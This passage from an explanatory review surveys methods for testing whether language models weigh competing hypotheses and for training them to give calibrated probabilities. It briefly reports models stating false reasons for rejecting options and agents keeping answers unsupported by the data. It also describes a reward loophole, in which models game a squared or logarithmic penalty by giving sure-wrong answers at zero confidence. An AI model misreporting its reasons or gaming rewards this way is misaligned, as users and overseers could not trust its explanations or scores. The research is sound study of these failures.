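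| *The Subterraneans* (never mentioned) | The film was a season of Chile's second football division | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The odd sentences come from other entries in the dataset, with the film's name substituted. The date of death is false, but that doesn't matter here because the only flaw Llama had listed was that the profile lacked one. The football sentence is a control of about the same length. Llama changed its answer only when the missing fact appeared in the profile with that flaw, and it then cited the new sentence as its reason.

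The stated reason therefore mattered in this case, but it was a poor one because the question doesn't ask about *The Hole in the Wall*. A careful reader would reject that film regardless of the director details in its profile.

Llama gave a reason only because Rastogi asked for one. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models explained what a rejected option lacked in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when asked. Accuracy barely changed, from 68.4% to 68.2%. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. The model may have made up a false complaint after rejecting the option, or it may have overlooked the fact and rejected the option for that reason.

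### What the controls revealed

The full experiment used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should get the same answer each time. It did in all 1,264 unedited repeats. Rastogi tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four and then six options per question, and three other models with four.

The table gives odds ratios. In the top left cell, the models switched to the edited option in 25 items only with the missing fact and in 7 items only with the unrelated sentence, so the odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57. The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons.

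| Comparison | First three models, four options | Other three models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against unrelated sentence, at the rejected option | 3.57 (p = 0.021) | 1.67 (p = 1.00) | 2.13 (p = 0.15) |
| Missing fact against unrelated sentence, at an unmentioned option | 2.83 (p = 0.24) | 3.25 (p = 0.25) | 4.40 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected option against an unmentioned one | 1.89 (p = 0.24) | 0.83 (p = 1.00) | 2.04 (p = 0.035) |
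| Unrelated sentence, at the rejected option against an unmentioned one | 2.11 (p = 0.35) | 1.22 (p = 1.00) | 4.00 (p = 0.0008) |

The ratio of 3.57 is based on only 32 of about 380 items. In all the others, the missing fact and the unrelated sentence had the same result. The missing fact produced a net gain of 18 switches, or just under 5% of the items. The result held when any one of the three models was removed.

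Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect on the unmentioned option. If a model really favors profiles that state the director's death, adding that statement to any profile that lacks it should make the model favor that film more. With four options, the effect went in the expected direction but was not significant (p = 0.24). With six options it was significant, but excluding Mistral raised the uncorrected p-value to 0.30.

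The most significant result came from the unrelated sentence, not the missing fact. With six options, the unrelated sentence changed the model's choice in 36 items only when it was in the rejected option's profile, and in 9 only when it was in the unmentioned option's. The sentence, about Chilean football, gave no reason to choose a film. But the rejected option is usually the model's second choice, and before any edit it had about twice the probability of the unmentioned one (0.14 against 0.06), so a small disturbance might be enough to put it ahead. Rastogi checked this on 87 items where the two options had closer starting probabilities. The effect persisted, at 8 items against 1, but 85 of the 87 items came from Llama, so the explanation remains open.

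When a model switches to a rival hypothesis after an experimenter adds evidence for it, the switch might have come from the edit itself rather than the evidence. To tell which, the experimenter also has to make the same edit with irrelevant content and compare the results.

The effect of the missing fact at the rejected option did not replicate on the other three models. That set was smaller, and all three models belong to the Qwen family or build on it, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The sentences also differed in more than relevance, since those stating the missing fact read more naturally. In the third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The sentences stating the missing fact also named another candidate more often (28.0% against 4.3%), but that doesn't seem to explain the result,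 because the effect grew among items where neither sentence named one.

Even identifying the model's answer was difficult. Rastogi also measured the probability the model gave each option when it had to reply with a single letter. The probability of *The Hole in the Wall* was 0.055 originally, 0.079 with the director's death and 0.089 with the football sentence, although only the director's death had changed the written answer. In 17.1% of the written answers that could be checked, an early version of the software that extracted the model's choice mistakenly selected an option the model had just rejected. That version would have produced six significant results instead of four.

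*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a much larger effect from adding a sentence to a model's own reasoning. When the sentence said that the agent's second-choice action was correct, the agent's forced choice switched to that action in every case where the action it eventually took had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. Controls with neutral and supportive sentences indicate that the content of the sentence mattered more than the extra text. But the sentence only claimed that another look at the grid favoured the second choice, without giving evidence.

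### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

An experimenter can also remove the evidence for the leading hypothesis, or change it so that it supports a rival. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did both with AI agents that analyse biological data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark that gives agents data on gene activity in individual cells. Each question came with the original data and three altered versions:

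- A harmless edit shuffles the cells and genes and renames identifiers, so the right answer stays the same.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence that supports the right answer.
- A reversal changes the data so that they support a different option.

For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a statistic that would decide the answer, and recalculated it for every version of the data. They therefore knew which answer each version supported, without relying on their own impression of an edit's effect.

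One question is which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The data support PECAM1. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from the data, and the reversal swaps its values with those of PAX7, another option. In all 16 runs on this question, from six agents, the answer on the original data was PECAM1. After the withdrawal, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was not in the dataset but still chose it as "the only option left". The answer changed to PAX7 after the reversal in only five runs, and in only three of those had the agent also reported, after the withdrawal, that the data could not settle the question.

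To count as evidence-grounded, an agent has to pass three checks on the same question:

evidence-grounded accuracy = P(correct on the original data, and changes its answer or reports insufficient evidence after the withdrawal, and gives the newly supported answer after the reversal)

The table shows percentages over all 18 questions. Biomni is a biomedical agent system, which here ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

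| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reported insufficient evidence after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | – | 28 | 67 | 39 |

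The three Claude models in the top rows averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% of their answers were evidence-grounded. Harmless edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. After a withdrawal, they reported in 35% of runs that they couldn't answer the question from the data, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. After a reversal, they kept the original answer in 30% of runs.

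This is partly because the questions forced the agents to pick an answer even if they knew the data were insufficient. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often after a withdrawal, and their accuracy on the original data did not change. The option did not help with reversals, where the data do support an answer.

Keeping the original answer after a reversal can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.97 for PECAM1 and 0.01 for PAX7, because it knows that PECAM1 is a standard marker. If the altered data are 20 times as probable under PAX7, PECAM1 is still almost five times as probable as PAX7. The edits lowered the agents' average confidence from 90 out of 100 to 69 after withdrawals and 77 after reversals. By the working criterion, an agent that keeps its answer but becomes less confident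 has not simply ignored the evidence.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust data that contradict known biology, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often than reversals in general (67% versus 61%).

Hiding the gene names gave clearer evidence of why the agents did not always follow reversals. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every name with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but they followed reversals in 93% of runs instead of 58%. They could analyse the data well enough to change their answer, and mostly did so when they had no familiar name to rely on.

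Other models did not detect the problem by reading the agents' records. Claude Opus 5.5, judging with the original answer key, scored a run that followed the reversal above one that didn't in only 12% of cases. This rose to 83% when the prompt asked the judge to grade whether the answer was based on the data.

### Withdrawals in other kinds of work

Removing evidence makes a case shorter, and a model may close it less often just because there is less information. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) controls for this by comparing cases that have lost the grounds for their conclusion with equally long cases that have kept them. A model trained to judge when to close an investigation closed cases without the grounds 26 percentage points less often than cases with them. The difference was 6 points for the same model before training and 7 for a Gemini model, and these two still closed 87%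 and 93% of the cases without the grounds. The comparison assumes that the removed items were the only sufficient grounds, but a model could sometimes have found others.

The effect was larger among the tool-using agents in *From Evidence to Action* (2026). When one decisive record was unavailable, three agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in about half of the cases. When a record contradicted a condition for acting, action fell by 55 to 70 points in the cases that allowed this test.

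Partial evidence can also make models less likely to repeat a wrong answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a hint naming a wrong answer, along with either neutral text or relevant text that did not state the right answer. Among responses that committed to an answer, 81.8% repeated the wrong one after a confident hint with neutral text, compared with 53.2% after the same hint with relevant text. With a hesitant hint, the figures were 58.6% and 29.5%. Confident wording therefore still had a large effect when models had relevant text.

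### Editing findings in a medical case

Doctors in training learn to ask how a diagnosis would change if a symptom were absent. A diagnostic system from March 2026 puts this question to language models. It comes from You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, and works as follows:

1. A model proposes three possible diagnoses and assigns the case to several copies of itself, each in the role of a medical specialist.
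2. For each diagnosis, a specialist picks out the findings that support it.
3. The specialist edits those findings and leaves the rest of the case unchanged. It can negate, remove, replace, weaken or intensify a finding, or insert a new one.
4. The model diagnoses each edited case, and software measures how much its confidence has changed.
5. The specialists discuss the edits with the largest effects and revise their diagnoses. If they can't agree, another copy of the model chooses from the original three.

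The measure in step 4 is the counterfactual probability gap:

gap = | P(d | original case) − P(d̂ | edited case) |

Here d is the original diagnosis and d̂ is the model's diagnosis for the edited case. If the model gives appendicitis a probability of 0.90, and 0.40 after the abdominal pain is removed from the case, the gap is 0.50.

But d and d̂ can be different diseases. If the edit makes the model switch from appendicitis at 0.90 to a kidney stone at 0.90, the gap is zero, although the finding decided the diagnosis. The software partly compensates by also measuring how different the two diagnoses are when it selects edits for discussion. The gap can also be large when the edited findings didn't support the original diagnosis. In the paper's worked case, the original diagnosis was a lung injury from a blood transfusion, with a probability of 0.000, and after the edit the model gave a different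 lung disease a probability of 0.404. The specialist concluded that the edited findings were important evidence, but they can't have been supporting a diagnosis that already had no probability. Using the same diagnosis d in both terms, and keeping the sign, would measure support for that diagnosis directly.

You et al. looked only at cases where Llama-3.1-8B's diagnosis stayed the same after an edit, and found that the probability of that diagnosis fell after 78.8% to 89.5% of edits, depending on the dataset. In a set of published case reports, negating a finding had the largest effect, with a median fall of 0.41.

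An irrelevant edit might also lower the probability, by strengthening a rival that deserves no support. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) found that irrelevant parts of a record can shift a diagnosis. In some hernia cases, entries about skin and rashes moved the model towards skin diseases or allergies, and removing those entries moved it back towards hernia.

The test is also weaker when the model writes its own edits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each tried to change 150 medical cases just enough to change the right answer. Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded. The most common failure was an edit that left the right answer unchanged, and keeping the same diagnosis after such an edit isn't evidence that a model fails to revise its conclusions when it should.

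The system as a whole was more accurate on average than the other methods for all seven models tested. Llama gained 13.2 percentage points over an ordinary chain of thought, while m1, a small medical model, gained 2.2. Without the case edits, Llama's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, but this test used only 30 cases, so the drop is six diagnoses. Computing the probability gap requires a model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

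### Why a Bayesian's next change of mind is unpredictable

All the tests so far need an edited case. Another approach looks for a pattern across many ordinary ones. Bayes' rule implies that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a reasoner's next change of belief from the current belief alone. To see why, average the posterior over every piece of evidence E that might turn up:

Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = Σ P(H and E) = P(H)

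The average posterior equals the prior, so the expected change is zero. In the server case, the database hypothesis had a probability of 0.33 after the first clue. The second clue had a 0.30 chance of showing errors that followed the traffic, which would raise that probability to 0.76, and a 0.70 chance of showing steady errors, which would lower it to 0.14. The average is 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.14, which rounds to 0.33. An engineer who already expects to become more confident in the database hypothesis should be more confident now.

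Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property is the basis of a test for language models by He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. Let b be the belief before a reasoning step, a probability between 0 and 1, and let Δb be the change after the step. The researchers fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the estimated slope:

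M = Σ (Δbᵢ − average Δb)(bᵢ − average b) / Σ (bᵢ − average b)²

The slope is the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. For a Bayesian, E[Δb | b] = 0 at every value of b, so E[Δb] = 0 and E[b × Δb] = E[b × E[Δb | b]] = 0. The covariance is E[b × Δb] − E[b] × E[Δb], so both it and the slope are zero.

A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, relative to the average change. The paper calls this belief entrenchment. With a slope of M = 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another will, on average, move 0.05 further upwards on the first than on the second. The slope describes a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up over several. If it stayed at 0.1 for ten steps, the gap between two beliefs would grow to about 2.6 times its original size, unless either belief reached 0 or 1 first.

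He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on forecasting questions, debates about opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. Each model was tested with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. With a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. The critical-thinking prompt made little difference overall, averaging 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no special prompt. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, but the researchers did not demonstrate such a link for the conference decisions.

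GPT-4o, rather than the models themselves, estimated these beliefs by reading the reasoning and assigning a probability after each step. It was told to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so the score partly reflects how GPT-4o responds to another model's arguments. Other judge models and two people gave broadly similar ratings, although the people rated only about 20 problems each.

### How poor reasoning can get a good score

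Bayesian updating implies a slope of zero, but a model can also get a slope of zero without it. A model that never changes its beliefs has Δb = 0 every time and gets a perfect score, however much evidence it ignores. A model that changes its beliefs at random, regardless of the evidence or its current belief, also has an expected score of zero. If every belief rises by 0.05 whatever its starting point, the intercept β₀ absorbs the whole change and the slope is again zero, even though the direction of the change is predictable.

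Errors in measuring the starting belief can also hide entrenchment. If the judge rates a belief too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which lowers the slope. This may have affected the paper's results. The only three negative scores with a chain of thought came from the prompt that told models to argue only for what they already believed, which should have produced the strongest entrenchment.

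A positive score doesn't always indicate bias either. A model may start by giving a hypothesis a probability of 0.6, work out the answer and end at 0.95, or start at 0.4 and end at 0.05. If the answers are right, the initial probabilities were too close to 0.5, and the reasoning corrected them.

When the correct update is known, researchers can measure whether a model fails to change its belief. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models a series of updates that strengthen or weaken a conclusion, and defines the BiasGap as accuracy on updates that agree with the model's current belief minus accuracy on updates that go against it. A model that always kept its belief would have the largest possible gap, because it would be right on every update of the first kind and wrong on every update of the second. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's own sequence of answers.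 Under this property, the model's predictions should not drift systematically as the sequence grows.

### A protocol for a single case

The following protocol combines the useful parts of these tests. The case and all its numbers are invented.

A shop's freezer is warm on Monday morning. A neighbour saw the street lights flicker on Sunday night, and the freezer is eleven years old. A model attributes the problem to a power cut, with a probability of 0.70, and assigns 0.20 to a failed compressor and 0.10 to an open door. Its stated reason for rejecting the compressor is that nothing in the record points to a fault. The tester wants to know whether the model treated the compressor as a serious candidate.

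1. **Record the starting point.** Ask for the answer and a probability for every cause, in 20 separate conversations.
2. **Strengthen the rival.** Add one piece of strong evidence for the compressor, and in another version a weak one. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses such pairs in medical cases, matching the type of finding, its direction, its format and its position in the record.
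3. **Weaken the leader.** Add evidence against a power cut without mentioning the compressor.
4. **Add irrelevant edits.** For each edit, write a sentence of similar length and style, about the same object and in the same place, that doesn't bear on the cause.
5. **Check the edits.** Have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers judge what each sentence supports, and estimate how strongly.
6. **Repeat and compare.** Run every version 20 times in new conversations, and compare each relevant edit with its irrelevant partner as well as with the original.

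Suppose the checker judges that the strong evidence is ten times as probable if the compressor failed as it is under either of the other causes, and that the weak evidence is twice as probable. The evidence against a power cut is a fifth as probable if the power was cut as it is under the other causes. Bayes' rule then gives the third column. The last two columns show invented results for the model.

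| Version | Added sentence | Compressor, by Bayes' rule | Compressor, model's average | Runs naming the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 of 20 |
| Strong evidence for the rival | The compressor did not start on a working supply | 0.71 | 0.62 | 15 of 20 |
| Weak evidence for the rival | The compressor was noisy last month | 0.33 | 0.29 | 6 of 20 |
| Irrelevant, about the compressor | The compressor has a blue label | 0.20 | 0.27 | 6 of 20 |
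| Evidence against the leader | The shop's meter recorded no interruption | 0.45 | 0.42 | 11 of 20 |
| Irrelevant, about the supply | The shop's meter has a grey cover | 0.20 | 0.21 | 3 of 20 |

Strong evidence raised the number of runs naming the compressor by 12, but the blue label raised it by three, so the content of the evidence accounts for about nine of the extra runs. That difference is roughly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Evidence against the power cut also moved the model towards the compressor, although the new sentence did not mention the compressor. The model therefore did weigh the compressor, but it responded to the weak evidence almost as it did to the label, and 20 runs are too few to detect such a small effect.

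Other results would have other meanings:

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Relevant edits change the probabilities in the right direction, but not the answer | The rival counted, and the evidence was too weak to put it ahead |
| Relevant and irrelevant edits about the compressor have the same effect | The model responds to the mention of the compressor, not to the evidence |
| Evidence for the compressor works, but evidence against the power cut does not | The model accepts support for a rival but doesn't test its leading hypothesis |
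| The model mentions the new evidence but keeps the same answer and probabilities | It noticed the evidence without using it |
| No edit changes the answer or the probabilities | The list was probably ritual, unless the model had strong grounds for its first answer |
| Answers to the original case already vary widely | The test needs more runs before it can show anything |

If no edit has an effect, the tester should try stronger evidence before calling the list a ritual, because two equally confident answers can rest on different amounts of evidence. Someone who has seen 6 heads in 8 tosses of a coin and someone who has seen 60 in 80 might both estimate a 75% chance of heads. If each then sees 16 more tosses with only 4 heads, the overall share of heads falls to 42% for the first person but only to 67% for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests language models by adding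 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes to a record of coin tosses and reading the model's prediction again.

The protocol tests whether evidence about the compressor can change the conclusion, not whether the model's written discussion of the compressor did. Judging a model also requires many cases. In Rastogi's four-option test of the first three models, the missing fact and the unrelated sentence led to different results in about one item in twelve, so a tester who tried only a dozen would expect to see one difference.

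## Training models to assign probabilities to several answers

The freezer protocol requires a model to give a probability for every cause. The usual training for reasoning models does little to encourage this, because it rewards one correct answer regardless of the model's confidence. Researchers have tried two remedies. One changes the reward so that it also scores stated probabilities, and the other trains the model on examples from a teacher that reasons by Bayes' rule.

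### What a reward for one answer teaches

Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone, and that nothing in their records separates the two groups. In training, a model earns 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for the wrong one. If it answers "appendicitis" with probability x, its expected reward is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

The average reward is largest when x is 1, meaning the model always answers appendicitis. That earns 0.6, while answering in proportion to the true probabilities earns 0.52. The slope is the same at every value of x, so training keeps pushing the model towards appendicitis however often it gives that answer. A similar reward did nothing to stop the parallel paths described earlier from turning into paraphrases.

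Appendicitis is the sensible choice for a model that may name only one disease, but the kidney stone then never appears in its answers. A hundred sampled answers would all name appendicitis, and self-consistency would give a confidence of 1 to a diagnosis that is right 60% of the time.

### Why squared error leads to the true probability

Now suppose the model also states a confidence q and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between q and the outcome. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

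p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. For appendicitis, the expected penalty is lowest at a confidence of 0.6, where it is 0.24. At a confidence of 1.0, it is 0.40.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute distance between q and the outcome is not one. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), which for p = 0.6 falls steadily as q rises, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to assign the answer a probability of 1.

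The squared penalty has a loophole if training uses nothing else. Its minimum, p(1 − p), is also zero when p is zero, so a model can escape it by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on the penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score became perfect. Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), keeps the point for a correct answer:

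R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With q equal to p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Appendicitis at 0.6 earns 0.36, a kidney stone at 0.4 earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing. The best response is therefore the likeliest answer with its true probability.

Some other proper scores would not work here. The logarithmic score penalises a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q). With that penalty, answering appendicitis with a confidence of 0.6 would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues observed this problem in a small game, where the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid option with a confidence of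 0, while the model trained with squared error made real predictions and got 34.4% right. On ordinary factual questions, though, training with the logarithmic score did not cause this failure.

### Results with calibration rewards

In the main RLCR experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. In a second experiment, they trained the same model on mathematics problems.

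| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward → RLCR | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |

The ordinary model gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers a confidence above 0.9, and these scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made the scores informative with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct, matched RLCR's calibration in mathematics and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78). But it needed a second large model and did worse on unfamiliar datasets.

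RLCR scores one answer at a time, and its reward does not take competing answers into account. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, where the model was still giving too much confidence to mutually exclusive answers.

### Several answers from one chain of thought

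Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to a set of answers:

1. The prompt asks for exactly K different answers.
2. The model writes one chain of thought, followed by the K answers and a confidence for each.
3. Software gives one point for every answer on the accepted list.
4. It subtracts the Multi-Brier score, the average squared distance between each confidence and whether that answer was right.
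5. It cancels the reward if two answers are the same or, in tasks with a single right answer, if the confidences add up to more than 1.

The reward for answers and confidences is

R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

With two answers allowed, naming appendicitis at 0.6 and a kidney stone at 0.4 earns 1 − 0.24, or 0.76. Naming appendicitis and an impossible disease at 0 earns only 0.48. In general, a candidate with probability p adds p − p(1 − p)/K, which increases with p, so the best set contains the K most likely answers with their true probabilities. Including the kidney stone now adds to the reward, which was impossible when the model could give only one answer.

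The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each problem in three tasks. DDXPlus contains patient records for which several diagnoses are acceptable. The HotpotQA questions had one right answer but lacked at least one necessary paragraph. MBPP asks for short Python programs, and different programs can solve the same problem. The table compares one three-answer response from the new model with three separate samples from a model trained with RLCR on single answers.

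| Measure | DDXPlus | HotpotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
| Tokens for all three answers | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |
| Accuracy of one answer | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| ECE of that answer | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |

For the three-answer model, the last two rows concern the first answer in its list. Coverage measures how many of the answers are correct. The paper's formula divides by K, but its table labels coverage as an average number of correct answers, so changes in coverage are easier to interpret than its absolute values.

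Coverage rose on every task, and the responses used less than half as many tokens as separate samples, which repeat much of the same reasoning. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses lowered its coverage on DDXPlus to 0.49, so the gain came from training rather than from the prompt. In a related comparison without confidence scores, 30 diagnoses from ten three-answer responses included about eight different ones, compared with about four among 30 separate single answers.

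The new model's first diagnosis was right less often, which matters to anyone who reads only the top of the list. Some of the extra variety in programs is also superficial, because the researchers counted two programs as different if their syntax differed. In one example, where the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits, two of the three "different" programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths. They differ only in which intermediate results they store.

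On HotpotQA, calibration got worse. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although its three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time. It should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. Lower confidences would have earned more reward, but training did not produce them.

Puri and colleagues did not test whether the model compares its answers with one another. The reward depends only on the answers, the confidences and the format. In the version without confidences, the prompt tells the model to think separately about why each candidate could be right or wrong. The model can do this without checking one symptom against all three candidates.

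The published reasoning does compare diagnoses to some extent. In one example, a patient is coughing blood and has a fever and sharp chest pain. The model wrote that a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, doesn't usually cause bleeding unless it is large. It still ranked embolism first at 0.45, citing the sudden onset of the pain, followed by pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The list of accepted answers included pneumonia and tuberculosis but not embolism. To test whether the comparison affected the probabilities, someone would have to change the bleeding or the onset of the pain and see whether the three numbers moved.

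### Copying a teacher that is sometimes wrong

Linlu Qiu and colleagues published a method called Bayesian teaching in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They fine-tuned a model to copy the recommendations of a program that reasons by Bayes' rule, instead of rewarding the model's own answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) describe the task and examine the resulting models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*.

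A user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's preferences stay the same throughout. The assistant recommends a flight, learns which one the user wanted, and tries again with three new flights. The Bayesian program keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences θ and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility:

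EU(flight) = Σ P(θ | choices so far) × U(flight, θ)

where U is the value of the flight to a user with preferences θ.

Suppose that after one round the program assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user caring only about price and 0.5 to the user caring only about speed. Flight A scores 1 for price and 0 for speed, flight B scores 0 and 1, and flight C scores 0.7 for both. The expected utilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the program recommends C. A user who cares only about price will choose A, so training on correct answers would use A as the label, even though the assistant has no evidence that this user prefers price to speed. A user with the same history who cares only about speed would produce the label B.

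In principle, training on correct answers could also teach a model about this uncertainty. The fine-tuning loss is the logarithmic score, which is proper, so with unlimited examples the model would learn that such users choose A and B equally often. In a limited set, however, each label depends partly on chance. The program gives the same label whenever the evidence is the same, which may explain why training on its answers works better even though they are often wrong early on. Even in the fifth round, it picks the user's favourite only 81% of the time.

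Tsvilodub and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B. In the fifth round, the version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, the version trained on correct answers 69%, and the original model about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. The first version's mistakes were also more reasonable. When it failed, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on correct answers.

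Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that Qiu and colleagues' training transferred to recommendation tasks with a similar structure. This shows that the training did more than make the model memorize flights, but those tasks are still very different from diagnosing a patient's illness or a server fault.

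### Changing a belief inside the model

Tsvilodub and colleagues read each model's choice from the probabilities it gave the tokens "1", "2" and "3". The models wrote no chain of thought, so any weighing of the options had to happen in their internal calculations. Probes could recover beliefs about the user's preferences from the activations of both trained models, and were more accurate on the model that had copied the Bayesian program.

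A recoverable belief may still have no effect on the answer, so the researchers changed the belief. For each preference, such as a liking for low prices, they averaged the activations from the 500 cases where the program held that belief most strongly. They then mixed this average into the model's activations and checked whether its recommendation changed in cases where the program's would change and stayed the same in cases where the program's would not. Averaged over the two kinds of case, the Bayes-trained model gave the right response 77% of the time, and the model trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time. A random change of the same size had hardly any effect. This is a causal test of weighing that does not rely on written reasoning.

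The researchers also put the beliefs recovered from each model into the expected-utility formula. For the Bayes-trained model, agreement with the program rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find, and its remaining errors came mainly from imperfect beliefs. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it held useful information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

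Bayesian teaching partly taught the model when to be uncertain, but left it too decisive overall. The Bayes-trained model tended to spread its probabilities more widely when the program did (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on correct answers). On average, though, it gave its chosen flight a probability of 0.74, while the program at its standard setting gave its own choice 0.46. Each training label named a single flight and didn't show how close the second choice was. The results come from one highly structured task and from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

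### Training on whole distributions

Zhang and colleagues put the missing information into the labels. They had a language model write short scenarios, such as a sports contest with a few known results, together with questions such as how strong a player is. The model then wrote a program for each scenario in Pyro, a language for probability models, to define how hidden quantities like strength and effort produce the results. Running the program gave a posterior for each question, spread over the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The fine-tuning loss compares this posterior with the probabilities that the student model assigns to the same numbers:

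loss = −Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ

Here pₖ is the program's probability for the number k and p̂ₖ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two distributions are equal. For comparison, the researchers trained students on the posterior's average alone. If a player is probably either very weak or very strong, with peaks at 20 and 80, the average is 50, a value the evidence makes unlikely.

The dataset has nearly 15,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics. After training, Llama-3-8B's estimates on new kinds of sports scenarios were closer to people's, with R² rising from 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as for the probabilistic programs themselves. Training on sports alone also reduced errors on healthcare questions.

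On existing benchmarks, the gains were mostly in calibration. Llama's calibration error on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.281 to 0.112 with full distributions and to 0.216 with averages, while accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one fitted amount, takes less compute and lowered the untrained model's error to 0.100. Training and scaling together lowered it to 0.069, so training improved calibration beyond what a uniform adjustment achieved.

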